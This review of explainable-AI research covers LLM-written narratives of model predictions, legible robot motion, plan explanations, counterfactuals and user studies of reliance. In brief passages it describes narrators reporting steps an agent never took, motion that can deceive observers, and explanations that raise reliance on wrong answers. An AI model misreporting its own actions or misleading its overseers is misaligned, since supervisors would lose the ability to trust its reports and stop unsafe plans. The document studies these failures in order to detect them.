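*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) tries to catch such errors by having language models criticize and revise each account. An evaluator extracts from the text each factor's importance rank, its value, and whether it raised or lowered the prediction. A program compares these with the SHAP table, and the narrator revises the text. Some versions add a critic that writes instructions for correcting each error, and some also add a coherence agent that suggests smoother wording.

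The researchers deliberately took their 100 starting accounts from the worst of four batches. The table shows how many the evaluator judged unfaithful when Claude Sonnet 4.5 played all the roles.

| Who gives feedback to the narrator | Before revision | After two revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | 30 | 3 |
| Evaluator and critic | 30 | 9 |
| Evaluator and rule-based critic | 30 | 8 |
| Evaluator, critic and coherence agent | 30 | 28 |
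| Evaluator, rule-based critic and coherence agent | 30 | 25 |

The coherence agent cancelled out most of the improvement. It sometimes suggested grouping similar factors, which changed their order of importance, or reversing a factor's effect so that it made more sense. It mainly harmed the ranking. In the fourth version, the share of correct ranks fell from 0.905 to 0.860, while the share of correct directions rose from 0.958 to 0.980. The comparison is slightly unfair, because systems without the coherence agent stopped revising an account once it was faithful, while systems with it kept revising and could introduce new errors.

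The evaluator also made mistakes. It had trouble ranking a "slight" influence against a "minor" one, and reported errors in accounts that were arguably correct. In the simplest version, the narrator sometimes avoided this problem by stating which factors were second and third most important. This wording sounds less natural but is easier for both a program and a reader to check.

Commonsense knowledge caused another kind of error. In one case, a lack of family support had raised a student's predicted chance of passing, but the narrator wrote that it had lowered the chance, as most people would expect. Like the HEX-RL filter that favoured human-like steps, a narrator with good common sense can remove the odd behaviour that a developer most needs to see. If an agent used a date without looking it up, a narrator working from its log might still report a lookup, because a sensible person would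 have done one.

### The same facts for different readers

A patient and a doctor need different accounts of the same prediction. In *Who Are You Explaining To?*, Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) present XstrAI, a system that adapts the account to its reader while keeping the evidence fixed. It creates a card containing the prediction, the SHAP values and limits on what the account may claim, and no later step can alter the card. For each audience, one language model plans the account, another writes it, and a third reviews it against the card and can request up to two revisions.

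The reviewer caught an error in an account for a patient at risk of stroke, which listed high blood pressure and gender among the reasons for a positive prediction although both had pushed the prediction toward a negative one.

Musicco and colleagues used GPT-5.4-mini to check whether accounts of diabetes and stroke predictions gave the right direction for each factor's influence. The accounts for doctors and data scientists scored 1.000, but those for patients scored 0.698. The patient accounts leave out numbers, which could make the direction harder to identify, but a simpler system with only an instruction to write for patients scored 0.99. The card kept the evidence fixed, but the extra planning and review did not preserve its meaning in the patient accounts.

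XstrAI also reorders the factors for patients, moving those they can change, such as body mass index, up by an average of 0.62 places and others, such as age, down by an average of 0.31. This may help a patient decide what to do next, but it could also make body mass index seem more important to the prediction than it was. The account could avoid this by stating which factor mattered most before discussing what the patient can change.

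Three language models ranked accounts from 14 versions of the systems. XstrAI's accounts came third for data scientists and first for doctors and patients, even though its patient accounts had the lowest score for direction in GPT-5.4-mini's check. In a survey of 15 people, five from each audience, the lay participants rated the patient accounts 4.2 out of 5 for being understandable but only 3.0 for increasing their trust in the system. Groups of five are too small to establish much.

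Musicco and colleagues explain single predictions, but a checked report on an agent's run could serve as the fixed card. For the bridge question, a developer's version would include the search that found no date, the calculator input and the label for each step. The person who asked could read a much shorter version: "The answer is 48 days, but the agent recorded no source for the date the bridge opened." This version can leave out the search for the library and the calculator, but it must mention the missing source, because otherwise the person would have no reason to check the date.

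## Making behaviour understandable by showing it

A visitor who sees a robot heading for the kettle has no time to read an account of its log, so she has to judge from its movements where it is going. A robot can move in ways that make this easier. Developers can also help people understand an agent by showing them well-chosen examples of its behaviour.

### Moving so that people can see the goal

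*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes legible motion from predictable motion, which are easy to confuse. Motion is legible if someone who doesn't know the robot's goal can infer it early. Motion is predictable if it matches what someone who knows the goal would expect.

Both definitions assume that people expect a robot to act efficiently. Let C(ξ) be the cost of a path ξ, such as its length. Cheaper paths are more predictable:

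predictability(ξ) = exp(−C(ξ))

For legibility, the formula describes an observer who has watched the robot travel from its start S to a point Q and considers each possible goal G:

P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) · exp(−C(S→Q) − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S))

Here V_G(Q) is the cost of the cheapest path from Q to G. The observer finds a goal less likely if the robot's path so far would be a wasteful way to reach it. Legibility is then the average probability the observer gives to the true goal, G_R, over a journey of duration T:

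legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(G_R | path up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt, with f(t) = T − t

The weight f(t) makes early moments count for more.

Suppose the tablet robot enters the living room to bring the resident her tablets. She and a visitor sit 2 metres apart against the far wall, 4 metres away, with the resident on the right. The robot could go straight to her, or first head for a point 2 metres into the room and 2 metres to the right, then turn back towards her. The table shows the probability an observer would give to the robot heading for the resident, if path length is the only cost and both people seem equally likely at first.

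| | Straight path | Path that swings right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 metre into the room | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| 2 metres into the room | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| 3 metres into the room | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Legibility, with weights of 3, 2 and 1 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Length of the whole path | 4.1 m | 5.1 m |

The wider path is more legible but about a metre longer, and the straight path scores about 2.6 times as high on predictability. Someone who already knew the tablets were for the resident might wonder what the robot was doing on the wider path. Dragan and colleagues' experiments supported the prediction that legibility and predictability can conflict in this way.

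In this example, wider swings would keep scoring higher because the formula includes only two goals, but a real observer might start to think the robot was going to the window. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, therefore limited how far a path could depart from the expected one. In their studies with novices, exaggeration within the limit made the goal clearer, but beyond it people found the motion confusing and became less confident that they knew the goal.

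Dragan (2015), in *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, also studied people working with a physical robot, and the results suggest that legible and predictable motion improved their task performance, trust and comfort. But the same mathematics can produce deceptive motion, which makes an observer infer the wrong goal, so a movement can mislead people just as a sentence can. Most studies of how people respond to robot motion took place in laboratories or public spaces, according to *But Where Are You Going*, a paper on mobile robots from Amazon, and workplaces may differ from these settings.

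The order of a software agent's steps could show what it intends, as the path of an agent moving through a room can. For example, an agent asked to clear out old files could start by creating a folder called "archive", which would suggest to a supervisor that it probably meant to keep them. If it started by listing the files, it could just as easily be planning to delete them. The supervisor would still need to watch the later steps, because an agent can create the folder and then delete everything anyway.

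### Correcting the person's picture of the task

Sometimes a robot's plan looks wrong to a person, however carefully the robot moves, because the person is mistaken about the situation. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) proposes keeping the plan and correcting the mistake. The robot's model of the task contains the starting facts, the goal, and each action's cost, preconditions and effects. The person has their own idea of that model, which may be wrong.

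The robot's plan π* is the cheapest in its own model, but may not be in the person's. A complete explanation is a set of corrections to the person's model that produces a new model M̂ in which

C(π*, M̂) = C*(M̂)

where C*(M̂) is the cost of the cheapest plan in M̂. The program looks for the smallest such set. Every correction must agree with the robot's model, so the program can't invent a convenient fact.

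Suppose the tablet robot can reach the living room through the hall (6 metres), the bedroom (8 metres) or the kitchen (9 metres). It goes through the kitchen, and the resident asks why. The robot's model differs from hers in three ways: a laundry basket blocks the hall, the bedroom door is shut, and the bathroom light has failed.

| What the robot tells her | Route she would now expect |
|---|---|
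| Nothing | Hall |
| The basket blocks the hall | Bedroom |
| The bedroom door is shut | Hall |
| The basket blocks the hall and the bedroom door is shut | Kitchen |
| All three facts | Kitchen |

The smallest explanation covers both the basket and the door. If the robot mentioned only the basket, its explanation would be true, but she would wonder why it hadn't gone through the bedroom. The robot also doesn't have to guess which alternative she had in mind, which Miller identified as a difficulty with contrastive questions. Its plan has to be at least as good as every other plan in the corrected model, so the explanation deals with whichever route she expected.

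The smallest explanation can stop working when the person learns more. In Chakraborti and colleagues' example, a robot called Fetch has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. Tucking in the arm also lowers the torso. Someone who knows none of this would expect Fetch to pick up a block, move and put the block down, and would not see why it tucks in its arm before moving. A single correction, that moving requires a tucked arm, is enough to explain this.

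But the person may later learn that Fetch's torso must also be lowered before it moves, and still not know that tucking in the arm lowers it. The plan would then seem to be missing a step. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore define a longer kind of explanation that remains valid whatever else the person learns about the robot's model. Fetch could add that tucking in its arm lowers its torso.

To see whether people explain plans in this way, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) asked students to play a robot in a damaged building. Each student explained 12 routes by marking corrections on a teammate's outdated map. The 12 students who only had to show that their routes were correct and as short as possible mostly marked every difference between the maps. Another 10, who had to use as little information as they could, mostly marked the smallest sufficient set of corrections. More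 students agreed that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient, and many added notes in their own words. This part of the research does not show whether the students' explanations would help anyone.

The method makes the demanding assumptions that the program already has the person's model and that the person can find the best plan as well as the robot can. It also treats all corrections as equally important unless a developer weights them differently. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that there may be several smallest explanations, and cites a study in which people valued some more than others even though they were equivalent in theory.

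An explanation of this kind shows why the plan is the best one according to the robot's model, without describing the search that found it. If the robot has mistaken a shadow in its camera image for a basket, its explanation will pass the mistake on to the resident. She can look in the hall and correct the robot, which Chakraborti and colleagues allow for. A policy learned by a neural network usually has no list of facts and preconditions that a program could compare with the resident's, so its developers need to explain it another way.

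### Choosing which moments to show

People can learn about a trained agent by watching it, but most of what it does is routine. HIGHLIGHTS, which Dan Amir and Ofra Amir published in 2018, selects a few important moments for them. Gajcin and Dusparic (2024), in *ACTER*, give its rule for the importance of a state *s*:

importance(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) is the agent's estimate of its total future reward if it takes action *a*, and the maximum and minimum are over the available actions. Suppose a Pac-Man agent in an empty corridor expects 52 points if it goes left and 50 if it goes right. The importance is 2, so the summary would leave this moment out. At a junction with a ghost on the right, the agent expects 50 points for left and 5 for right. The importance is 45, so the summary would probably include this moment.

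Because the scores come from the agent, a summary can miss the agent's worst misunderstandings. An agent that never learned ghosts are dangerous might expect about 50 points whichever way it went. The rule would then give the junction a low score, even though a developer would want to see it.

A summary is also limited to situations the agent has been in. Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, trained an agent to reach a goal in a small world of four rooms, always starting in the same one. It did well from there but usually failed when it started in another room. Recordings did not show the agent in the room where it later failed, whether they were chosen at random or to show critical moments, which were identified by how sure the agent was of its action.

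One method interrupts the agent at a random point, has a second program steer it somewhere unfamiliar, and then lets the agent carry on. The resulting videos show what the agent would do there. Because the second program uses ordinary moves, it can only take the agent to places the agent could really reach.

Frost and colleagues tested this with three groups of ten people. Each person watched ten videos, then answered ten questions about the agent in a different starting room by choosing its real behaviour from three continuations.

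| Videos | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Agent steered to unfamiliar places | 36.4% |
| Critical moments | 14.6% |
| Random recordings | 4.0% |
| Guessing | 33.3% |

People who saw the steered videos did little better than chance, but significantly better than the other two groups, who did far worse than chance. One of the false continuations came from a program that always reached the goal, and people who had watched only successful runs may well have picked it. The researchers noticed that some participants assumed an agent that does well in one situation will do well everywhere. Accurate recordings of an agent at its best can therefore give people a less accurate idea of it than they would have had without seeing any.

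In a second task, people had to predict whether the agent would succeed. Those who saw the steered videos were right 69.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for critical moments and 63.2% for random recordings, but the differences were not significant.

### Changing the situation

A counterfactual explanation shows what would have to change in a situation for the agent to act differently. Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, define a counterfactual state as the original state with the smallest change that makes the agent choose another action. In one of their Space Invaders images, the agent moves left and shoots. When they remove one enemy from the image, the agent moves right instead, so that enemy affected its choice.

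Such images can help a developer decide between two possible reasons for an agent's behaviour. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) describes a Pac-Man agent that does not take the shortest route to a pill. It may be avoiding a ghost, or it may not have recognized the route. If it takes the route once the ghost has gone, avoidance is the more likely reason. A rule-based robot can answer a "why not?" question from its rules, but here the developer infers the answer from the change in the agent's behaviour.

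GANterfactual-RL creates these images with a neural network originally designed to transform pictures, for example by turning horses into zebras. It sorts game images into groups by the action the agent takes in each, then learns to turn an image from one group into a realistic image from another while changing as little as possible. The agents took the intended action for 46% to 70% of the new images, depending on the agent, compared with 17% to 28% for images made with the method of Olson and colleagues.

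An image meant to show what would change an agent's action is a false explanation if the action stays the same, however realistic the image looks. This is easier to detect than a false rationale, because a developer can give the image to the agent and discard it if the agent doesn't act as expected. An image that does change the action can still mislead if it alters several things at once, since people may attribute the new action to the wrong one.

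### What people learned from counterfactuals

Olson and colleagues found that counterfactual images helped non-experts identify a flawed agent. Huber and colleagues set people the harder task of working out what three Pac-Man agents were trying to do. One agent chased blue ghosts, one wanted power pills and one avoided ghosts. Participants saw five important moments for each agent, selected by a version of HIGHLIGHTS, and chose up to two objects they thought mattered most to it. They earned a point for each agent if they chose the right object and no wrong ones.

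| What participants saw | Number of people | Average score out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| The five moments only | 30 | 0.80 |
| The moments with Olson and colleagues' counterfactuals | 28 | 1.18 |
| The moments with GANterfactual-RL's counterfactuals | 23 | 1.65 |

GANterfactual-RL's images did significantly better than both alternatives. Huber and colleagues report that participants who saw these images earned 50% of the maximum score (though 1.65 out of 3 is 55%), compared with 37% for people in an earlier study who saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the agent. A more reliable comparison is with the group in the same study that saw no counterfactuals, which earned 27%.

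Some of the improvement may be due to which participants were excluded. The researchers recruited 30 people for each group and excluded those who rushed, wrote nonsense or never looked at a counterfactual. This removed seven people from the GANterfactual-RL group and nobody from the group without counterfactuals, so the GANterfactual-RL group may have had a larger share of careful participants.

Although some groups understood the agents better, the groups did not differ significantly in how well they picked the agent that would score more points or survive longer. Huber and colleagues suggest that choosing correctly also requires knowledge of the game. People tend to assume that an agent that survives longer will score more, but an aggressive one can earn a lot by eating blue ghosts.

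Counterfactual images can also suggest ways to prevent a failure that were not possible. An image might show that a car would not have crashed in the left lane, even though another vehicle was blocking that lane. Gajcin and Dusparic's program, ACTER, looks for changes to the agent's last few actions that would have avoided the failure. It favours sequences that change few actions, change recent ones, and still work if the other drivers behave differently. In a driving simulator, it found such a sequence for 89% of crashes.

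The researchers tested these explanations on 60 people, with no expertise required. All of them saw which action to change, but only half also saw what the car should have done instead. After ten examples, participants had to diagnose nine new crashes without explanations.

| | With the alternative action | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the action to change | 42.59% | 42.22% |
| Found how to prevent the crash | 17.03% | 18.5% |

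Showing the alternatives made no significant difference. Both groups had some explanation, so the study didn't test whether either kind was better than none. People who saw the alternatives still rated the explanations as more useful and more detailed, and said they were more confident that they understood the agent. Gajcin and Dusparic worry that these people might rely on a system they don't understand.

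In the Pac-Man study, by contrast, GANterfactual-RL's images improved people's understanding but did not make them more satisfied, and some participants complained about visual flaws. A developer who had chosen between methods by asking people how satisfied they were would have made the wrong choice.

The tasks also differed in difficulty. In Pac-Man, participants had to identify one object that an agent responded to, using explanations that each covered a single moment of play. Preventing a crash required participants to follow several vehicles over several steps and apply what they had learned to a new situation. The results suggest that counterfactuals are more useful for finding out what an agent responds to than for teaching non-experts to repair its mistakes. Gajcin and Dusparic think developers familiar with such agents might benefit more, but their study didn't test this.

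### When to show and when to tell

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sorts more than 250 papers by whether they explain a whole policy, a sequence of events or a single action. The same distinction helps in deciding what to show. Someone choosing between agents needs to see a range of behaviour, including failures, while someone asking about one action needs to see what would have changed it.

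Showing is the better choice when people need to know what a robot is about to do and react quickly. The visitor can step aside as soon as she sees the robot turn, without understanding its plan. Showing also helps when a developer suspects a particular cause and can remove it, as with the ghost.

Words are better than movement for explaining a robot's behaviour when the person cannot see the reason for it. Even if the robot moves carefully through the kitchen, the resident will not learn from its path that the bedroom door is shut. The robot could turn towards the kitchen early, so that people there can see it coming, and also tell her about the basket and the door.

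Showing has drawbacks too. The legible path in the living room was almost a quarter longer than the direct one, and a robot that took such paths all day would make fewer deliveries. A robot can also make its behaviour easier to understand by choosing the plan that people expect, but Chakraborti and colleagues note that this plan may be inefficient or impossible for the robot. In the flat, for instance, both of the shorter routes are closed.

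Counterfactuals take time to compute. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) compares four methods on an agent that moves bicycles between five stations in a simulated hire scheme. A version of GANterfactual-RL needed about 16 hours of training and then produced each explanation in less than a millisecond. But 18% of the situations it generated were impossible, breaking rules such as the limit on how many bicycles a station can hold.

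The other three methods search for situations that the agent could reach. They needed no training and produced no impossible situations, but took 35 to 191 seconds per explanation. An investigator can wait that long, but the care agency's supervisor has to decide before the robot reaches the kettle.

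## Testing explanations with people

The care agency's supervisor has a few seconds to decide whether the tablet robot should carry on. Finding out whether the robot's explanation helps people make that decision requires a trial with people, because the robot's log can show only whether the explanation is true.

Researchers can ask people whether they like an explanation, test whether it helps them predict what the system will do, or test whether it helps them make better decisions. Each test is harder to pass than the one before. The decision test comes closest to what *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* calls utility, which is whether an explanation helps people achieve their own goal.

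### Do people like the explanation?

Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023) tested XAIstories, a system that turns technical explanations into narratives, in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*. GPT-4 wrote some narratives from SHAP values and others from counterfactual explanations. The researchers showed 66 members of the public SHAP narratives for two predictions each (for example, that a student would fail mathematics) and asked whether each narrative was a convincing interpretation of the prediction. People answered yes 93.2% of the time.

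Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) overstate this result in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. They report that users found the narratives more convincing than the original explanations alone in 93% of cases for SHAP and 90% for counterfactuals. But the 66 participants had no SHAP values to compare the narratives with. For counterfactuals, the abstract of the published article, *Tell me a story! Narrative-driven XAI with Large Language Models*, gives a figure of over 78%, which is also the share of people who found the narratives convincing, not more convincing than an alternative.

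Martens and colleagues also asked 82 people about pictures that an image classifier had mislabelled. Each person wrote a short explanation of the error and then compared it with one from GPT-4. In one picture, the classifier had mistaken a lighthouse for a missile, but it changed its answer when the researchers blurred a cloud. When GPT-4 had this information, it wrote that the cloud might resemble a launch trail. Without it, GPT-4 wrote that the lighthouse itself was shaped like a missile.

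People found GPT-4's explanation at least as convincing as their own 75.4% of the time when it had the information about what changed the classifier's answer, and 66.8% of the time when it didn't. In the latter case GPT-4 could only guess from the picture's contents and the wrong label, yet its guesses were nearly as convincing. (Some of them may have been right, since the lighthouse's shape could have mattered too.)

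Data scientists were less positive. The 36 in the study also saw the SHAP values, and they found the narratives convincing 77.8% of the time. Only 38.9% felt more confident in their own understanding with a narrative, although 91.7% thought it would make a general audience more confident. Five objected that the narratives assumed things that weren't necessarily true. One published narrative wrongly describes a loan applicant as living in "their own house", when the applicant's data show a rented home.

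In a final survey, 68 people played a bank employee and answered four questions about credit decisions, once with a narrative and once with a plot of SHAP values.

| Question | Narrative | SHAP plot |
|---|---|---|
| Which sentence best sums up the reasons for the assessment? | 83.8% correct | 33.8% correct |
| How would the model's decision change if these two features rose or fell? | 64.7% correct | 48.5% correct |
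| Which statement matches the explanation? | 67.6% correct | 61.7% correct |
| Which credit decision would you make? | 44.1% agreed with the model | 44.1% agreed with the model |

The differences on the first two questions were statistically significant. The prompt may explain part of the large gap on the question about summaries. It told GPT-4 to end each narrative with a summary, so people who read a narrative had something close to the answer in front of them. Most participants (72.1%) preferred narratives for speed, but they took 10.6% longer on average to answer with them, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

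People may be poor at judging how well they will remember an explanation. *Data storytelling meets interpretable machine learning* (2026) describes a survey in which non-experts rated data stories and SHAP plots on eight qualities, including whether they aid long-term memory. To measure memory itself, researchers would have to ask the same people a week later what they remembered.

### Can people predict the system?

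Asking people how a model's decision would change if an applicant's details changed is a small test of prediction. Researchers use the term "simulatability" for how well people can predict a system's behaviour after seeing its explanation.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested this with StrategyQA, a collection of yes-or-no questions that depend on unstated facts, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Their test has two phases:

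1. The participant sees a question, the model's answer and a follow-up question, and predicts how the model will answer the follow-up. The model may be wrong, so the participant has to predict its answer and not the correct one.
2. The participant sees the same material together with the model's explanation, and predicts again.

The benefit of the explanation is the difference between the two:

gain = accuracy in phase 2 − accuracy in phase 1

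For example, "Do all birds fly?" might become "Do some birds fly?" If the model answered no to the original question and explained that penguins can't fly, a participant could reasonably predict it would answer yes to the follow-up.

Hong and Roth first used language models as the judges who made the predictions. Explanations produced an average gain of about 0.30 for a weaker judge and 0.15 for a stronger one, which had less to gain because it already predicted fairly well without them. Explanations the model wrote after answering helped slightly more than its chain of thought. They also made the judges less likely to assume that the model would repeat its original answer, especially when that answer was wrong.

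Some of these gains may come from the judges guessing more often rather than more accurately. The judges first had to decide whether they could infer an answer. On one set of follow-ups, the weaker judge scored 0.405 without explanations, worse than a coin toss, probably because it often declined to guess.

The gain for people was much smaller. In a study with 28 volunteers, accuracy rose from 0.614 to 0.634 after they saw explanations. That is about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. Average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Nobody made both predictions without an explanation, so some of that increase may simply come from a second look.

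The participants' notes suggest that the explanations sometimes helped because they included a rule or fact that also applied to the follow-up. One explanation mentioned that a programme gives free or cheap school lunches to eligible students, and a participant used this to work out what the model would answer about guaranteed lunches. But details could also distract. After reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, a participant concluded that the model would judge police officers' work dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as an example of a persuasive explanation that doesn't determine the model's next answer.

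Developers can't assume that a language model's gain will carry over to people. On the questions that people had answered, the judge's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

The participants were also predicting the behavior of an old model, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The language-model judges predicted GPT-3.5 and Llama-3.3 as well, and much stronger models had replaced all three by 2026. Newer models might write more informative explanations. Explanations prevented about one in twenty of the errors made by Hong and Roth's volunteers, compared with up to about a third when models made the predictions in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*.

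### Do people make better decisions?

Someone who can predict a system's answers might still not know when to follow them. Marusich and colleagues gave 320 people short descriptions of real cases and asked them either whether a student had passed a class or whether an adult earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, and three quarters of the participants also read an explanation written in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Each person made 20 decisions and found out after each one whether it was right.

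The researchers predicted in advance that more persuasive explanations would increase reliance and reduce accuracy. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.44), while reliance did (p = 0.03), but not in the expected order. Only people who read neutral explanations followed GPT-4o significantly more often than people who saw its predictions alone. The increase for mildly persuasive explanations was not significant, and extremely persuasive ones had less effect, perhaps because people found the exaggerated language hard to believe.

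GPT-4o was right in roughly 67% to 76% of cases, but Marusich and colleagues found that much of the extra reliance on it was on wrong predictions. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so the finding is tentative until other researchers test it.

People can come to rely on an AI much more while the accuracy of their decisions hardly changes. For example, suppose people make 100 yes-or-no decisions with advice from an AI that is right in 70 of them. Since there are only two options, anyone who rejects a wrong answer makes the right decision.

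| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers people follow, out of 70 | 56 | 63 |
| Wrong answers people follow, out of 30 | 15 | 21 |
| Wrong answers people reject | 15 | 9 |
| Reliance (all answers followed) | 71 | 84 |
| Correct decisions | 71 | 72 |

The explanations persuade people to accept seven more right answers and six more wrong ones. Reliance rises by 13 and accuracy by one. In general,

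accuracy = p·r + (1 − p)(1 − w)

where p is the share of the AI's answers that are right, r is the share of those right answers that people follow, and w is the share of wrong answers that they follow. In the table, explanations raise r from 0.8 to 0.9 and w from 0.5 to 0.7. If the same explanations came from an AI that was right only 60% of the time, accuracy would fall from 68% to 66%.

Accuracy also gives every mistake the same weight. If the 100 answers were plans that the tablet robot proposed, and 30 of them were unsafe, the explanations would lead the supervisor to approve six more unsafe plans and stop seven fewer safe ones. The supervisor would make one more correct decision overall, but an unsafe plan can scald somebody, whereas a needless stop delays work by a few minutes.

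Persuasion may have done harm in other ways too. About 23% of the people who read persuasive explanations were more accurate than GPT-4o, compared with about 30% of those who saw predictions alone or neutral explanations, but this difference was not statistically significant. People who read the extremely persuasive explanations also took longer to decide. The researchers started timing only after the whole explanation had appeared, word by word, so the true delay was even longer.

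The study used explanations from March 2025. Marusich and colleagues later generated some explanations with newer models and compared the texts. They didn't expect people to respond very differently to the newer ones, but they have not repeated the experiment.

### Giving people something to check

An explanation might be more useful if people can compare it with the evidence behind the answer. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026, reprinted as a chapter of Sun's thesis) asked 208 people to assess eight claims from fact-checking websites, such as that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. An AI system gave each claim a verdict of true or false and a percentage for its certainty. The researchers chose the claims so that half the verdicts were wrong.

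One group of participants read an explanation of the verdict. Another read an explanation of the system's certainty, which showed where the evidence agreed or conflicted. The last group saw only the verdict and the percentage. Everyone could open the two documents the system had used before choosing whether to use the verdict or do more research.

| What the explanation covered | Used the verdict when it was right | Used the verdict when it was wrong |
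|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.83% | 35.51% |
| The verdict | 76.09% | 39.49% |
| The certainty | 71.43% | 32.14% |

People in all three groups could often tell good verdicts from bad ones, and the differences between the groups were not significant. Warren and colleagues expected explanations of certainty to reduce overreliance. The figure in the last row is the lowest, but the study doesn't establish that the explanations reduced overreliance. Some participants found them contradictory and confusing. In the windmill example, the explanation listed one passage that increased the system's certainty and two that reduced it, and the reader had to work out how they combined.

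In earlier studies that offered links to outside sources, only 10% to 28% of people clicked on them. In this study, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, probably in part because they didn't have to leave the page. They also named the evidence as a basis for their decisions more often than anything else.

But explanations reduced this checking. Without one, 83% of people opened every document, compared with 57% of those who read an explanation of the verdict and 55% of those who read an explanation of the certainty. Skipping documents saves time if the explanation reports them accurately, but people who skip them won't find any inconvenient passage it leaves out. Warren and colleagues warn that selective quotation could be very persuasive, particularly when documents are long.

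The study concludes that access to the evidence enabled people to judge the system's output well. But every group had the evidence, so the study can't show how much it helped. Measuring that would require another group with the same verdicts and explanations but no evidence. The percentages also measure reliance rather than how accurately people judged the claims, because people who chose to do more research did not necessarily reach the right verdict.

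People who trusted the system more tended to use its explanations more and the evidence less. The correlations were weak (0.26 and −0.29), and they don't show whether distrust led people to check the evidence or checking it made them trust the system less.

### Misleading people without meaning to

Warren and colleagues removed source names from the documents, so participants looked for other signs of quality. Some took statistics as evidence that a document was credible, although a bad source can also contain statistics.

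Numbers can have the same effect in explanations. In a case study in *Explainability Pitfalls* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2021), people placed unwarranted trust in numerical explanations, although nobody had tried to manipulate them. Ehsan and Riedl use the term "explainability pitfall" for harm that an explanation causes without its designers intending or foreseeing it, and distinguish it from a dark pattern, which is a deliberately deceptive design. A lender would be using a dark pattern if it wrote vague explanations to discourage rejected applicants from appealing. If it added exact percentages in good faith and applicants then assumed that the decision must be correct, that would be a pitfall.

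Satisfaction ratings are a poor way to find pitfalls. People in the Frogger study were least satisfied with the robot that displayed numbers, but people can dislike numbers and still defer to them. The confidence that Hong and Roth's volunteers gained also looks like a pitfall. The model's explanations were not meant to inflate confidence, and researchers who surveyed only how confident people felt would have counted the increase as a success.

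Nobody intends a pitfall, so asking designers about their aims won't uncover it. Ehsan and Riedl propose preventive strategies for research, design and organizations. For the tablet robot, researchers could look for misplaced trust before the agency buys it, and designers could leave out percentages that supervisors can't interpret. The agency could also assign someone to record each time an explanation misleads a staff member.

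### Designing a trial for the tablet robot

To find out whether the robot's explanations help supervisors stop unsafe plans, the agency would need to compare groups of supervisors. One group could see only the robot's next step and a stop button, while a second group also saw the explanation. A third group could see explanations that a language model wrote without access to the robot's log. If the third group did as well as the second, the benefit would come from having something to read, or from the pause it creates, rather than from the facts in the log. The third group is worth including because GPT-4's guesses about the lighthouse were convincing.

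The trial must also include unsafe plans. If every plan were safe, supervisors would do best by approving them all, so the most persuasive explanation would produce the best results. Deciding how many unsafe plans to include is harder. A system that is wrong half the time, as in Warren and colleagues' study, gives researchers plenty of mistakes, but it may make people more suspicious than they would be of a robot that rarely fails. The agency could run some sessions with many unsafe plans, to see whether supervisors can recognize them, and others in which unsafe plans are as rare as they would be at work.

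Feedback matters for a similar reason. Participants in Marusich and colleagues' study learned the correct answer after every decision, so they could work out how much to trust GPT-4o. A supervisor who stops the robot, however, rarely finds out whether it would have hit the kettle.

The participants should be the people who will use the explanations. Warren and colleagues and Marusich and colleagues both recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and few of those people estimate strangers' incomes as part of their jobs. The agency's supervisors would know more about the flats and might be watching several robots at once. They would also use the explanations for months, whereas most of Marusich and colleagues' participants finished within 20 minutes, which is too short to show whether people stop reading explanations once they become routine.

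A small pilot study can reveal that participants are doing a different task than the researchers intended. Warren and colleagues had five people think aloud as they worked. The researchers first asked whether each claim was true, but after three sessions they saw that participants were reading the documents and ignoring the AI system. They changed the question to whether to use the system's verdict and set a limit of five minutes per claim, after which participants paid the system more attention. The change also made it a study of reliance, so it reports little about how often people judged the claims correctly.

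The agency then has to decide how many decisions to collect. A common rule of thumb for comparing two groups is

n ≈ 16·q(1 − q) / d²

where n is the number of decisions in each group, q is the average of the two proportions and d is the difference between them. With that many decisions, a study has about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In the invented case with 100 decisions, accuracy rose from 71% to 72%, and detecting that would take about 33,000 decisions in each group. The share of wrong answers that people followed rose from 50% to 70%, which would take only 96 wrong answers in each group. These figures assume that all the decisions are independent. If each supervisor makes many of them, the agency needs more.

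A trial can therefore be large enough to show that explanations make people accept more wrong answers, but far too small to show their effect on accuracy. Marusich and colleagues had about 1,600 decisions for each style of explanation. By the same rule, they could have detected a difference in accuracy of around five percentage points, but would probably have missed a difference of one or two points. Their result is good evidence against a large benefit from the explanations, but a small benefit or harm remains possible.

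Someone who reads other people's studies before choosing an explanation should be wary of these signs:

- **The study reports trust or reliance as a single figure.** In the invented case, reliance rose by 13 decisions in 100, which looks like a success until somebody separates the right answers from the wrong ones.
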